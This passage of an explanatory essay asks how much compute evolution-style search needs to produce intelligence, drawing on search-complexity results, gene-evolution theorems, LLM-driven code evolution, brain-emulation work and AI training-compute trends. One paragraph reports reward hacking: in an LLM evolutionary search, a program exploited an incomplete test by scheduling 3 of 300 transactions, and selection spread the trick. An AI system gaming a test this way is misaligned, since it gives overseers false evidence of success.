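The same runs support Sempere's point that counting only the computation in the agents' brains can be misleading. Even if 60,000 agents had been alive throughout, their networks would have performed about 6 × 10^15 FLOP over the two million time steps. The chip could have performed up to about 4 × 10^19 FLOP in ten hours, some 6,000 times as much. It spent the rest of its time simulating the world, moving data and waiting. This overhead can be far larger than the networks' computation when agents are this simple,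 but its share of the total should shrink if the agents have larger brains and the world stays the same.

Walking to find food is a long way from human-level intelligence. Walsman hopes that larger simulations will produce animals as clever as octopuses or birds, but says nobody knows yet whether that would take an enormous world or a fairly small, well-designed one.

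## When is a rare step expensive for every kind of search?

Rewarding intermediate stages helps only if a test can detect them. Suppose instead that good designs are extremely rare and that every other design scores zero, however close it is to a good one. The scores then give the designer no guidance until the search succeeds, so a step that was improbable for evolution takes a lot of compute for every kind of search. Computer scientists have calculated exactly how much, using strings of ones and zeros in place of genomes or brains.

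### One string that scores and a trillion that don't

In the problem that computer scientists call Needle, one string of *n* bits scores 1 and all the others score 0. A failed trial rules out only the string tested, so the best possible method is to test strings at random without repeats, as *Complexity Theory for Discrete Black-Box Optimization Heuristics* (2018) explains. On average, this search tests half the strings, which is about 2^(*n*−1) trials, or about 5 × 10^11 for 40 bits.

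This limit applies to every black-box method, meaning one that can submit candidates and get their scores but has no access to how the test computes them. *Choosing the Right Algorithm With Hints From Complexity Theory* (2021) points out that the limit covers hill climbing and evolutionary algorithms.

Needle is the case in which Erdil's multiplier is right. Suppose evolution on one planet tests *M* different candidates, a small fraction of the 2^*n* possibilities. Its chance of success is *p* = *M*/2^*n*. The designer needs 2^*n*/2 trials on average, which equals *M*/(2*p*), the number evolution makes on 1/(2*p*) planets. Never repeating a candidate halves the average from 2^*n*, and no search method can reduce it further.

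If each trial meant simulating one human brain from birth to age 32, at 10^24 FLOP, the compute in the evolution anchor would cover 10^17 trials, enough on average to find a needle of 57 bits. Every ten additional bits multiply the required compute by about 1,000, so a needle of 100 bits would take 6 × 10^53 FLOP, a compute multiplier of 6 × 10^12. A brain surely involves more than 100 yes-or-no design choices, but the compute required depends on how many of them have to be right before any test shows an improvement.

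### The same forty bits with a signal

Now let the score be the number of correct bits before the first wrong one. A string whose first seven bits are right and whose eighth is wrong scores 7. Computer scientists call this problem LeadingOnes, and a very simple evolutionary algorithm can solve it. The algorithm copies a string, flips each bit of the copy with probability 1/*n*, and keeps the copy if it scores at least as well as the original.

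To improve, a copy must flip the first wrong bit and leave the correct bits before it unchanged. An improvement takes about *n* trials early in the search and 2.7*n* near the end, or 1.72*n* on average. About half the bits are already right when the search reaches them, so it needs only about *n*/2 improvements. Multiplying the two gives 0.86*n*² trials in total, which agrees with the exact formula in *Lower Bounds from Fitness Levels Made Easy* (2021). For 40 bits that is about 1,400 trials, and Needle takes 400 million times as many.

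Tuning the algorithm matters much less than having the signal. According to *Fourier Analysis Meets Runtime Analysis* (2023), the best fixed mutation rate reduces the total to about 0.77*n*², or roughly 1,200 trials. A designer who knows what the score means can flip the first wrong bit every time, which takes 21 trials on average.

### When the signal stops short of the goal

Most real problems probably lie between these two. In a third problem, called Jump, the score rises with the number of correct bits until only *k* are wrong. Fixing some of those *k* bits then lowers the score, and only fixing all of them at once reaches the target. This is a fitness valley, like those real populations have to cross.

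Reaching the edge of the valley takes at most a few hundred trials when *n* is 40. The last step, across a gap of *k* bits, takes about *n*^*k* trials by mutation, because a copy has to flip exactly the right *k* bits. For a gap of five bits, that is 40^5, or about 10^8 trials, which rises to 2.5 × 10^8 after allowing for the chance of also spoiling a correct bit. With a gap of eight bits or more, this algorithm takes longer than testing all the strings blindly, because most of its copies stay close to a string that small changes can't improve.

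The table shows how much other methods reduce the cost of the last step when the gap is five bits.

| Method for crossing a five-bit gap in 40 bits | Average trials |
|---|---|
| Mutation, flipping one bit per copy on average | 2.5 × 10^8 |
| Mutation, flipping five bits per copy on average | 3.5 million |
| Trying every set of five flips once | 330,000 |
| Recombining two strings that have no wrong bits in common | About 1,000 |

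Recombination builds a new string from parts of two parents. *Parent Selection Mechanisms in Elitist Crossover-Based Algorithms* (2026) describes how this can cross the valley. Mutation first spreads the population over many different strings at the valley's edge, and recombination then combines two of them. If each parent has five wrong bits, all in different places, the child inherits the right bit at all ten places with probability 1/2^10, or one in 1,024. For a gap of *k* bits, this takes an average of 4^*k* trials, however long the string is. *Achieving Tight O(4^k) Runtime Bounds on Jump_k* (2024) proves that genetic algorithms can achieve running times of this order, because their populations become almost as varied as possible.

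This depends on keeping the population varied. *Escaping Local Optima using Crossover with Emergent or Reinforced Diversity* (2016) reports that recombination without mutation quickly makes a small population uniform, leaving little to combine. It also depends on having many strings at the edge of the valley with mistakes in different places. If every route up led to the same string, recombination would be useless.

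A designer who suspected this structure could find the target without using recombination or crossing the valley. They could climb to the edge of the valley nine separate times, which takes a little over 1,000 trials in total, and then take the most common value at each position across the nine resulting strings. Each string is wrong in only five of its 40 positions, so this gives the target about nine times in ten.

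### How long does it take to find a new gene?

In *The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation*, Chatterjee, Pavlogiannis and colleagues (2014) studied a similar question about genes, asking how the time needed to find a gene with a new function grows with *L*, the gene's length in DNA letters (about 1,000 for the average bacterial gene). They assumed that a gene gives no selective advantage until it performs the new function at some minimum level.

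Any sequence that matched an ideal one at a large enough share of positions counted as a success, so the target was a broad peak rather than one exact sequence. Outside the peak, all sequences were equally fit, so the population changed at random, one letter at a time.

DNA has four letters, so a random sequence matches the ideal at about a quarter of its positions. Chatterjee and colleagues proved that this share is a sharp threshold. If matching a quarter of the positions is enough for success, the expected time is polynomial, growing no faster than some fixed power of *L*. If success requires matching more, the expected time grows exponentially, so each added letter multiplies it.

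The reason is that random changes do more harm than good to a sequence that is better than average. If half the letters are right, the next mutation spoils a correct letter with probability 1/2. It corrects a wrong one with probability only 1/6, because it must hit a wrong letter and replace it with the right one of three alternatives. Mutations therefore move the sequence away from the ideal three times as often as towards it. This is also why a single search can take exponentially long on average even if it starts a few steps from the peak.

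If a gene of 1,000 letters works when at least half of them are right, about one sequence in 10^64 works. Bacteria have had at most about 10^14 generations since life began, and Shulman and Bostrom estimate that around 5 × 10^30 bacteria and similar cells are alive today. If that many cells had each tried a new sequence in every generation, they would have tested at most about 5 × 10^44 sequences, which is 19 orders of magnitude too few to expect to find one that works.

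Chatterjee and colleagues showed that the obvious ways to speed up the search don't solve the problem. Running many independent searches is not enough unless the number of searches is exponential. Recombination speeds up the search by at most a factor of *L*. Scattering many peaks at random through the space helps, but even an exponential number of peaks may not be enough.

Repeatedly restarting from somewhere close to the target does work, though starting close is not enough without the restarts. Organisms sometimes copy a gene by accident, which leaves the spare copy free to change. If the existing gene is only a few mutations from one with a new function, each duplication is a fresh attempt from a good starting point. Most copies mutate away from the target and never succeed, but the number of attempts needed grows only as a power of the gene's length, *L*. For example, if a gene of 1,000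 letters needs three particular changes, its first three mutations will be the right ones about once in 4.5 billion attempts, and bacteria routinely make that many. Chatterjee and colleagues call this process regeneration. It works like a checkpoint, which lets a designer return to a good starting point.

The theorem gives the search time for a landscape that is flat except for a peak. It does not show that any particular gene's landscape is flat, and some functions may be common enough to appear in random sequences. In 1993 the biologists David Bartel and Jack Szostak found a new RNA catalyst in a pool of random RNA.

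The theorem applies even less to brains. Once animals had nervous systems, every birth supplied a working one as a new starting point, so evolution benefited from regeneration throughout the period that the anchor covers. Exponential waits are easier to imagine for the first neuron, or for another component with no close predecessor. A designer searching for such a component could try to broaden the peak by measuring levels of function too low for natural selection to act on.

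### Can a landscape be hard even if every step helps?

A search can also be slow when every step toward a peak improves fitness. In *Complexity of evolutionary equilibria in static fitness landscapes*, Kaznatcheev (2013) studied a standard model in which the effect of each gene depends on *K* other genes. He proved that for *K* of two or more, some of these landscapes have starting points from which every uphill path to a peak is exponentially long. A population that starts there can reach a peak without crossing a valley, but only after an enormous number of small improvements.

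He also proved a broader limit by showing that the problem is PLS-complete. PLS is the class of problems that ask for a local peak, a solution that no small change can improve, and in which each small change can be checked quickly. A PLS-complete problem is as hard as any in the class. Most researchers believe that some problems in PLS can't be solved in polynomial time. If they are right, no evolutionary process can quickly reach even a local peak on every landscape of this kind. *When is local search both effective and efficient?* (2024) notes that the limit then covers all algorithms, including ones that don't move by small steps, so it applies to designers too.

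In 2019 Kaznatcheev developed this into a general argument, published in *Genetics*, that computational complexity constrains evolution. The University of Oxford's *New research using theoretical computer science to understand evolution* compares his hard landscapes to a mountain that has become a maze. *Simulating Evolution on Fitness Landscapes represented by Valued Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (2019) describes one of his examples, a landscape with 2*n* genes and a single peak. A population that always adopts the best available mutation takes 2^(*n*+1) − 2 steps to reach that peak, or about 2.1 million steps with 40 genes.

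The starting point here differs from the peak in only two genes, and a landscape of this type always has a direct uphill route to the peak. The population could therefore have reached it in two steps if it had not taken the largest gain each time. A designer who tested all 780 pairs of changes would also find the peak. So when one method takes exponentially long, even a sensible one, that is not evidence that other methods would take as long.

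Kaznatcheev's worst-case results prove that some landscapes in a class are hard, but whether the landscape of possible brains is one of them is an open question. The results also concern the time to reach a peak, and nobody has shown that the human brain is at one. A population on a hard landscape keeps improving as it climbs, so Kaznatcheev thinks such landscapes could explain how evolution can keep improving organisms indefinitely. AI designers need to reach human level, which could be well below any peak, and the theorems don't give the time for that.

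*How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* comes closer to the question by treating the adaptation of minds to their environment as a search problem. It considers several theories of how minds avoid impossibly long calculations. In three of them, evolution equips the mind with shortcuts suited to its environment, such as a toolbox of simple rules or a set of specialised modules, but no algorithm can reliably find the right shortcuts in polynomial time. In a fourth, evolution only has to select general-purpose problem-solving ability, which is tractable, and the hard part of the search is left to the individual.

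If human intelligence is mainly general-purpose, the search for it may not have faced this difficulty, though the paper allows that such a mind could still have been nearly impossible to evolve for other reasons. Even the specialised minds might have been easy to find in the environments that animals actually lived in, because "reliably" means in every possible environment.

### What can a designer use besides scores?

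Black-box limits apply to methods that learn only from scores. Designers usually have more to work with.

One advantage of engineered search is that it can use gradients. Search by mutation has to test a change to determine whether it helps. Backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks, calculates the slope for every adjustable number in a network, meaning how a small change to that number would affect the score. Even for a network with a billion adjustable numbers, calculating all the slopes takes about as much computation as running the network three times. But on a landscape like Needle, all the slopes are zero. Gradients also guide changes only to the numbers within a design somebody has already chosen, so they don't directly help with choosing a different kind of design.

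Designers can also use the structure of a problem to speed up a search. *All ascents exponential from valued constraint graphs of pathwidth three* (Kaznatcheev and Volgering, 2026) constructs landscapes on which every uphill path from a certain starting point is exponentially long, so any method that only climbs is slow from there. But each position interacts with only a few others, and the interactions form a chain. A program given these interactions can work along the chain, considering at most four positions at a time and recording the best result for each combination. This finds the highest peak on the whole landscape, and with 40 positions it takes roughly 600 small calculations.

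Prior knowledge can help even with Needle, and it doesn't have to be very good. Suppose a designer can guess each of the 40 bits with better than even odds:

| Chance of guessing each bit correctly | Average trials to find the target |
|---|---|
| 50% | 10^12 |
| 60% | 7 × 10^8 |
| 80% | 7,500 |
| 90% | 68 |

At 60% accuracy, the designer is wrong about 16 of the 40 bits in a typical guess but still needs over 1,000 times fewer trials than someone guessing blindly. This does not contradict the black-box limit, because the designer's knowledge did not come from the scores. But it means the rarity of good designs among all possible designs can be a very poor guide to their rarity among the designs an informed person would try.

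### From random mutations to language models

AutoML-Zero, a Google project from 2020, searched for machine-learning algorithms built from basic mathematical operations, without any ready-made components. When Esteban Real and colleagues generated programs at random for a very simple prediction task, only about one in 10^7 did better than a standard linear method. Evolving programs by mutation and selection worked better than random generation, and its lead grew as the tasks became harder. Evolution eventually produced small neural networks that learned by backpropagation. Partial successes on these tasks evidently scored better than failures, so selection could guide the search toward good programs even though random generation rarely found them.

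Those mutations were random. In newer systems, a language model takes an existing program as input and generates a change to it. Shulman and Bostrom listed several inefficiencies of natural selection, including that it doesn't use similarities in the effects of different mutations. A language model trained on a lot of code can use such similarities.

The best known of these systems is AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025. It found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best general method of the previous 56 years. Its developers also tested it with parts removed. On matrix multiplication, results were worse when a single small language model made all the proposals. On both matrix multiplication and a sphere-packing problem, results were worse when the prompt left out information about the problem, or when the model always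 started from the same initial program instead of building on earlier successes.

Later experiments support the importance of good proposals. *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025) compared a system that relied on what its language model already knew with a version that first looked up relevant research. On a task about predicting the properties of molecules, the share of kept candidates that beat the starting program was 24% without the research and 100% with it. The best score rose from 0.791 to 0.797 without the research and to 0.815 with it.

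Even a few sentences of expert advice can help a search succeed. In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) ran an evolutionary system called ShinkaEvolve on a circle-packing problem. It matched the published result in all three runs when the prompt included expert hints, but in only one of three when the prompt included almost none.

### How much does the evolution add?

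Researchers disagree about how much selection contributes when a language model makes the proposals. In *CodeEvolve* (2025), the full evolutionary method beat repeated prompting from the same starting point on every problem tested. In *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026), where the task was to write programs for managing mobile networks, prompting alone gained little after the first few attempts, while the evolutionary searches kept improving throughout their 64 proposals.

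Gideoni and colleagues got a different result when they gave each method the same budget of $20 per problem. On nine mathematical problems, they compared ShinkaEvolve with asking a language model for many independent programs and keeping the best. The simpler method matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems. A second method, which showed the model some earlier programs that had run successfully but did not favour the better ones, matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six.

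Part of the disagreement is about whether to count proposals or tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) found that a proposal in an evolutionary search used on average 5.7 times as many tokens as an independent attempt, mainly because the prompt included earlier programs. Comparing equal numbers of proposals therefore gives evolutionary search a much larger token budget.

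With equal numbers of tokens, evolution beat independent attempts by 5% or less in 12 of the 15 combinations of task and method. In the other three, all on the Heilbronn problem, it won by 23% to 28%. The Heilbronn problem is to place points so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. Oved and colleagues explain that improving a good program keeps producing gains on this problem, whereas on the other four tasks a fresh attempt is almost as good. So Heilbronn resembles LeadingOnes, while on the other tasks most of the progress comes from the model's first guesses. Evolution's results were still improving when the comparison ended, so its advantage might grow with more tokens.

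*Evolution or Illusion?*, a companion paper by Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), found that the best way to divide a budget also varies by task. A few long runs work better on some tasks, and many short runs work better on others. On one task, the method that looked worst in a single run was the best of the three when each got forty runs.

Searches of this kind may involve few stages. Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, examined 121 runs of 100 steps each. The line of descent from the starting program to the best one typically contained only six programs on mathematical tasks and four on programming tasks. Even with good proposals, most of the budget went to branches that did not lead to the best program. About 30% of the lines of code that the models added were exact copies of lines they had deleted earlier.

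Changing the problem can help more than searching harder. On one of the nine problems in Gideoni and colleagues' comparison, mathematicians had reached a score of 0.3523 after years of work, and AlphaEvolve and the other methods all reached 0.3521 (lower is better). The researchers then rewrote the problem so that it covered a wider class of functions and was easier to optimise. With the new version, every method, including the simplest, reached 0.3482 for the same $20. In the terms used for Needle, the researchers had moved to a space where good designs were easier to find.

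None of these experiments tested a needle-in-a-haystack problem, because every task had an automatic score that rewarded partial success. The models had also learned from human work on related problems. The results are good evidence that informed proposals can make it possible to find rare designs with little compute when people already understand the area, but weak evidence about a component of intelligence that resembles nothing in human knowledge. The budgets also leave out the compute used to train the language models.

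A score can also lead a search away from its goal. In Oved and colleagues' tests, one program had to schedule 300 database transactions. It scheduled only three but scored five times the baseline, because the test didn't check for the rest. Selection then spread the trick until the 69 highest-ranked programs in one run all used it.

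## What if nobody can tell what the lucky ingredient was?

Designers can copy a lucky step in evolution with little compute only once somebody has identified it. Even a rough idea of where to look can cut a search from a trillion trials to a few thousand, but designers may not have one, because they may not know what the luck consisted of.

Shulman and Bostrom suggest two hidden kinds of luck, and both would be hard to identify. An obscure feature of the worm-like ancestor that humans share with octopuses would leave no fossil. We also couldn't tell from the dates of evolutionary events on Earth whether most planets with animals reach a dead end, where the first nervous systems to evolve can't scale up but still prevent better ones from evolving.

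Looking for a feature that intelligent animals have and other animals lack may not reveal the ingredient either. The ancestor that humans share with octopuses was also an ancestor of nematodes and earthworms, so even the simplest worms could have the ingredient without using it. More distant relatives such as jellyfish might lack it, but they differ from humans in so many other ways that the comparison would not single it out. We have no dead ends to compare, because biologists would not evolve on planets where the wrong kind of nervous system took over.

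Clever animals could mislead designers. Shulman and Bostrom point out that chess programs beat people at chess, but programmers can't easily adapt their algorithms to other tasks. An octopus or a crow might likewise have a brain that works well at its current size but would not scale up.

### Twenty conditions, five of which matter

An invented example shows how much this ignorance could hinder the search. Suppose designers who plan to rerun evolution have a list of 20 conditions that might have mattered, such as a certain type of synapse or a certain order of environments. A run produces intelligence if it includes all of a particular five, but nothing of interest if it includes only four of them. The designers can't tell which has happened until the run is finished.

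There are 15,504 ways to choose five conditions from 20, so finding the right set by testing them one at a time takes up to 15,504 full runs, and about half that on average. If each run uses as much compute as the evolution anchor, the total could reach 1.6 × 10^45 FLOP.

If designers can measure the effect of each necessary condition by itself, 20 partial runs are enough to find all five. If each partial run used a thousandth of the compute of a full run, all 20 would add only 2% to the compute needed for the one full run that follows.

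Designers could also switch on all 20 conditions. If none of them does harm, the first run succeeds, even if nobody knows which five mattered. The designers could then identify those five by switching off one condition at a time and seeing which runs fail.

Harmful conditions make this harder. The table assumes that any one of them ruins a run.

| Harmful conditions among the 15 unnecessary ones | Full runs until the first success |
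|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| One | Up to 21 |
| Five | About 730 on average |
| All 15 | Up to 15,504 |

If one condition is harmful, the run with everything switched on fails, and the designers then leave out one condition at a time. If five are harmful, the designers can try sets of ten conditions, because 252 of the 184,756 possible sets of ten include everything necessary and nothing harmful. They have to search through the sets of five only if every unnecessary condition is harmful.

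The list of 20 could also be missing evolution's ingredient. Every run would then fail, and the designers couldn't tell whether they needed a longer list or more compute.

In 2006, Takahashi and Yamanaka solved a problem much like this one when they turned ordinary mouse cells into stem cells, which can develop into many kinds of tissue. They began with 24 genes that earlier research had linked to embryonic stem cells, according to *Induced Tissue-Specific Stem Cells and Epigenetic Memory in Induced Pluripotent Stem Cells*. No gene worked alone, but all 24 together did. They then left out one gene at a time, which narrowed the list to ten, and repeated the process until they had four. There are 10,626 ways to choose four genes from 24, but their method took only about 60 tests if they tested each combination once.

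Testing the genes one at a time would have failed, so the researchers needed to be able to switch them all on together. They knew which 24 genes to try because they had real embryonic stem cells to study. They could also recognise success easily, because they had engineered the mouse cells to survive a drug only if a gene typical of stem cells became active.

### How long did it take to explain the citrate users?

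Identifying the lucky ingredient can take years, even when scientists have the organism and its history. One *E. coli* population evolved the ability to use citrate around 2003, about 15 years into an experiment. By 2008, researchers had rerun its evolution from frozen samples and found that earlier mutations had made the trait more likely, but they had not identified which mutations.

In *Genomic analysis of a key innovation in an experimental Escherichia coli population* (2012), Blount, Barrick and colleagues sequenced the genomes of 29 bacteria from different points in the population's history. The population had split into three long-lived branches, and the researchers worked out which branch most of the bacteria in the replays belonged to. In the branch that had produced the original citrate users, 8 of 37 bacteria gave rise to new citrate users, compared with 4 of 152 in the other two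 branches combined. Blount and colleagues inferred that there were at least two enabling mutations, one from before the branches separated and one found only in the successful branch.

Blount and colleagues could not identify the enabling mutations. These produced no known trait that researchers could screen for, so the only way to recognise a bacterium that carried them was to let its descendants evolve and wait for a rare success. The team suspected a mutation in a gene called *arcB*, but repeated attempts to move it between strains failed.

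They did learn roughly how the enabling mutations worked. When they gave bacteria many active copies of the citrate gene, the original strain and all three branches could grow on citrate, but only those from the successful branch grew well. The enabling mutations therefore made the citrate gene more useful, though they may also have made the final mutation more likely to occur.

In 2015, about 12 years after the trait appeared, Erik Quandt and others identified one enabling mutation. *Fine-tuning citrate synthase flux potentiates and refines metabolic innovation* reports that it is a single-letter change in *gltA*, a gene for an enzyme in one of the cell's main energy pathways. The researchers established its role by changing the letter back in an early citrate user. The mutation that lets citrate into the cell had been roughly neutral, but without the *gltA* change it became so harmful that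 the first citrate users would almost certainly have died out.

Neither shortcut from the 20-condition example works well here. In the original strain, the *gltA* mutation alone slowed growth on acetate, the food it helped later strains use, so a researcher who tested it by itself would have rejected it. Leaving it switched on is also a poor choice, because it held back the bacteria's growth once they had the further mutation that allowed full use of citrate. Later mutations reversed its effect.

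### A dead end in a flask

Three years later, Leon and colleagues put an active copy of the citrate gene into strains from throughout the population's history and measured how well each competed. The added copy gave the original strain an advantage of about 1%, close to the smallest difference they could detect. It was harmful in 11 of 23 later strains, and in five of those it reduced competitive fitness by more than 20%.

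In the lineage that eventually succeeded, the gene would have been harmful from about generation 10,000 to generation 20,000, roughly neutral between 25,000 and 27,000, and beneficial by 29,000. For thousands of generations, this population was in something like the dead end that Shulman and Bostrom describe. Mutations that had spread because they helped the cells in other ways were keeping them from evolving the ability to use citrate. One of these may have been a mutation in the gene *nadR*, which appeared in this lineage at about the right time. All 12 populations in the experiment have mutations in that gene, which might help explain why 11 of them never evolved the trait.

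Leon and colleagues list the *gltA* mutation among the candidates for reopening the route. If it did reopen the route, evolution needed it only because of earlier changes in the same lineage, and a designer who began with the original strain could do without it. A designer may therefore not need an ingredient that was essential in evolution's history.

The 12-year delay doesn't measure compute, since a few laboratories did the work and spent most of their effort on bacteria, not computers. But they were in an unusually good position because they had complete genomes, a history they could rerun, and live ancestors in a freezer, which nobody has for the worm that lived 560 million years ago.

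### What is a finished brain worth?

Shulman considers it an advantage for AI designers that scientists can study and dissect animal nervous systems. Copying a whole brain resembles switching on all 20 conditions, because a sufficiently complete copy would include the lucky ingredient, whatever it was.

It would also let experiments use much less compute, because each test would run one brain instead of rerunning evolution. Shulman and Bostrom put the simplest useful models of a neuron at about 1,000 FLOP per second, a more realistic one at 1.2 million, and very detailed ones at up to about 10^10. With the most detailed models, simulating 10^11 neurons for 32 years would take about 10^30 FLOP. If designers had to run 15,504 such lifetimes to find five necessary features, the total would still be less than a millionth of the evolution anchor.

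The hard part is making the copy. Biologists usually start with a connectome, a wiring diagram showing which neurons connect and through how many synapses. They have had one for the worm *C. elegans* since 1986. The worm has only 302 neurons, yet a project to simulate the whole animal was still under way in 2026.

The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) gives several reasons. Simulations of the worm leave out neuropeptides, chemical signals that change how neurons behave. Different groups have collected the data in different formats, and no single laboratory has all the necessary skills and equipment. Existing brain models can predict activity only over seconds.

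Models of the fruit fly have been more successful. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues, 2026) reviews several recent ones. One model of the fly's brain takes the strength of each connection from the wiring diagram and uses the same simple equations for every neuron. It predicted which neurons drive feeding and grooming, and experiments confirmed most of the predictions. Other models copy the wiring of the fly's visual system. Researchers adjusted the unknown properties of the neurons until the network could do a visual task, and these models then predicted how particular neurons in real flies respond.

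Minnick and colleagues asked how much the wiring can do without any such adjustment. They simulated 172,433 neurons from the brain and nerve cord of one fly, kept every setting from the earlier brain model, and connected the network to a simulated body. The simulated fly reached 95% of the odour sources in nine arenas. When they shuffled the connections but kept each neuron's number of connections and whether each one excites or inhibits, it reached 18%.

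This is good evidence that the pattern of connections matters, but it does not show that the wiring can steer a fly. Minnick and colleagues themselves wrote the rule that turns the fly towards an odour. The wiring mainly contributed one number to the rule, which sets how strongly the fly approaches or avoids the odour. In a simpler arena, they removed the brain region that produces this number, and the fly reached none of the three odour sources. When they set the number by hand, the fly reached all three again.

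The failures are more useful to someone looking for a missing ingredient. Only seven of 15 pathways with known roles in behaviour passed outright. In one that failed, a neuron that triggers the fly's escape jump did not activate the next neuron in the chain. An electrical connection joins the two in a living fly, but the diagram records only chemical connections. The pathway worked once the researchers added a substitute.

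They also found that a smell activated 68% of the cells in a layer used for learning about odours, compared with 5% to 10% in real flies. Reducing one class of synapse to 15% of its original strength brought the figure into a realistic range.

In both cases, Minnick and colleagues could find the fault because other biologists had measured what the living pathway does. Nobody has made a comparable measurement for a feature that lets brains scale up. Flies also descend from the ancestor that humans share with octopuses, so a fly's brain could contain the hidden feature with no visible sign of what it is for. A human brain would be a better place to look, but it has about 500,000 times as many neurons as this model, and no complete wiring diagram of one exists.

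### Does it have to be evolution's ingredient?

Engineers don't need to find evolution's ingredient if another way works. Shulman and Bostrom make the general point that evolution shows one way to produce human intelligence, which need not be the only way or the easiest for engineers.

Biology offers some support. *Betwixt Mine Eye and Heart a League Is Took* recounts that, a year after Takahashi and Yamanaka's result, one group turned human cells into stem cells using two of the same four genes and replacing the other two. Later studies found conditions in which the conversion works without *SOX2*, *KLF4* or *c-MYC*, three of the original four. The citrate replays also produced varied solutions. Of the 19 new citrate users that Blount and colleagues examined, eight had duplicated the citrate gene in different ways, six had a mobile piece of DNA inserted beside it, and others had larger rearrangements.

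But all 19 had mutations affecting the same gene, *citT*, which could be switched on in many ways. Similarly, many different designs for intelligence might all depend on one component.

For AI, the best evidence that another route works would be a system that matches people across a wide range of tasks without copying any obscure feature of brains. The range matters because success at one task, such as chess, may reveal little about others. Performance that kept rising as systems grew larger would also be evidence, since the dead end Shulman and Bostrom describe is a design that does not scale. If several very different designs all kept improving, the necessary ingredients would probably be easy to find. If they all stopped improving at a similar level, however much compute they used, a missing ingredient would become more likely.

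Systems that learn from human writing are less direct evidence, because the writing comes from brains that already have the ingredient. Still, one success would largely answer the question of how much compute the search needs, even if nobody worked out what evolution's lucky ingredient was. The compute designers had used, including on failed attempts, would be enough to succeed.

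## What does the compute used to build AI so far show?

AI developers have never used more than a tiny fraction of the computation in the evolution anchor. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, took almost 10^27 FLOP to train, according to Epoch AI estimates reported in Info Data's *Quanta matematica serve per addestrare un'intelligenza artificiale?* (2026). That is about 100 trillion times less than the anchor's 10^41 FLOP. Before Astra's release, the largest training run Epoch AI knew of was Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Even if these estimates are off by a factor of several, the gap would still be roughly 14 orders of magnitude.

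The table extends Cotra's 2020 comparison of AlphaStar's training with the animal kingdom, using her figure of 10^25 FLOP per second for all animals together. The GPT-1 figure comes from Parekh's *AI Loops 101 (Part 3)* (2026).

| System | Year | Training compute (FLOP) | Time animals take to perform as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | 2018 | 1.8 × 10^19 | 2 millionths of a second |
| AlphaStar | 2019 | 10^23 | 0.01 seconds |
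| GPT-3 | 2020 | 10^23 | 0.01 seconds |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | 50 seconds |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | Just under 10^27 | Just under 100 seconds |

Epoch AI estimates that training compute for the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that pace, a training run of 10^41 FLOP would still be 20 years away, and sustaining the pace would eventually take far more chips and electricity than exist today.

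A direct comparison slightly exaggerates the gap, because Cotra claimed that 10^41 FLOP would probably be enough with the methods of 2020, and developers now get more out of each FLOP. She expected better algorithms to make training about 30% more efficient each year, but efficiency roughly tripled each year, according to the Epoch AI data in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. Six years of tripling multiply efficiency by about 700, so training GPT-6 Astra with 2020's methods might have taken 7 × 10^29 FLOP, which is still 11 orders of magnitude below the anchor.

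### What AI can do with this much compute

GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and has helped solve long-standing open problems, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. It also scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to work out.

AI systems can also work for much longer without help. The evaluation group METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person, and looks for the length at which an AI system succeeds half the time. The newsletter Import AI (2026) reports that this length rose from about 30 seconds in 2022 to about 12 hours in early 2026. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, 2026) reported that the abilities useful for AI research were also becoming harder to measure.

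But AI systems still can't replace a competent employee across a whole job. In November 2026, Epoch AI gave real tasks from its own work to six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two that lead its capabilities index. None met the standard it expects of employees, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. GPT-6 Astra scored only 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer. In AI research, agents write code and run experiments, but people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*.

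### What the gap proves

Each ability that AI systems already have took engineers far less compute than evolution used. This is true however lucky evolution was. Even if Erdil's correction raised the anchor to 10^47 FLOP, a system that can do research-level mathematics would still have taken only 10^27 FLOP to train.

AI's successes are also free of the selection effect that makes evolution's success so hard to interpret, because observers could evolve without ever building computers that solve open problems in mathematics. If workable algorithms were as rare as they are in Shulman and Bostrom's Hard Intelligence scenario, engineers would probably have made much less progress, so AI's record is evidence against that kind of difficulty. It is not evidence about the odds of complex cells or a suitable climate, but AI designers can ignore those odds.

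A different selection effect limits what we can infer from this evidence. Engineers tend to achieve the abilities that need the least compute first, so the abilities AI still lacks are not a random sample of human abilities. If one component of human intelligence were extremely hard to find, AI could improve at everything else for years before anyone noticed it was missing.

An AI system that lacked a necessary component might stop improving as it grew, but this has not happened so far. Training compute grew about 50-million-fold between GPT-1 and GPT-6 Astra, and *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* judges that performance has mostly kept rising as the trend predicted. Claude Fable 5.2 then set a record on Epoch AI's capabilities index, scoring above the trend for earlier reasoning models, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. However, developers changed their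 methods along the way. Since 2024, for example, many models have worked through a problem at length before answering. These results therefore show that developers found ways to keep improving their systems, but they don't show that one design scales all the way to human level.

### Learning from human writing

All the language models in the table learned from text that people wrote using evolved brains and thousands of years of accumulated knowledge. A model can learn from a proof without having to discover it, much as ESM3 learned from natural proteins without repeating the evolution that produced them. Training compute therefore doesn't measure how much compute it would take to find intelligence unaided.

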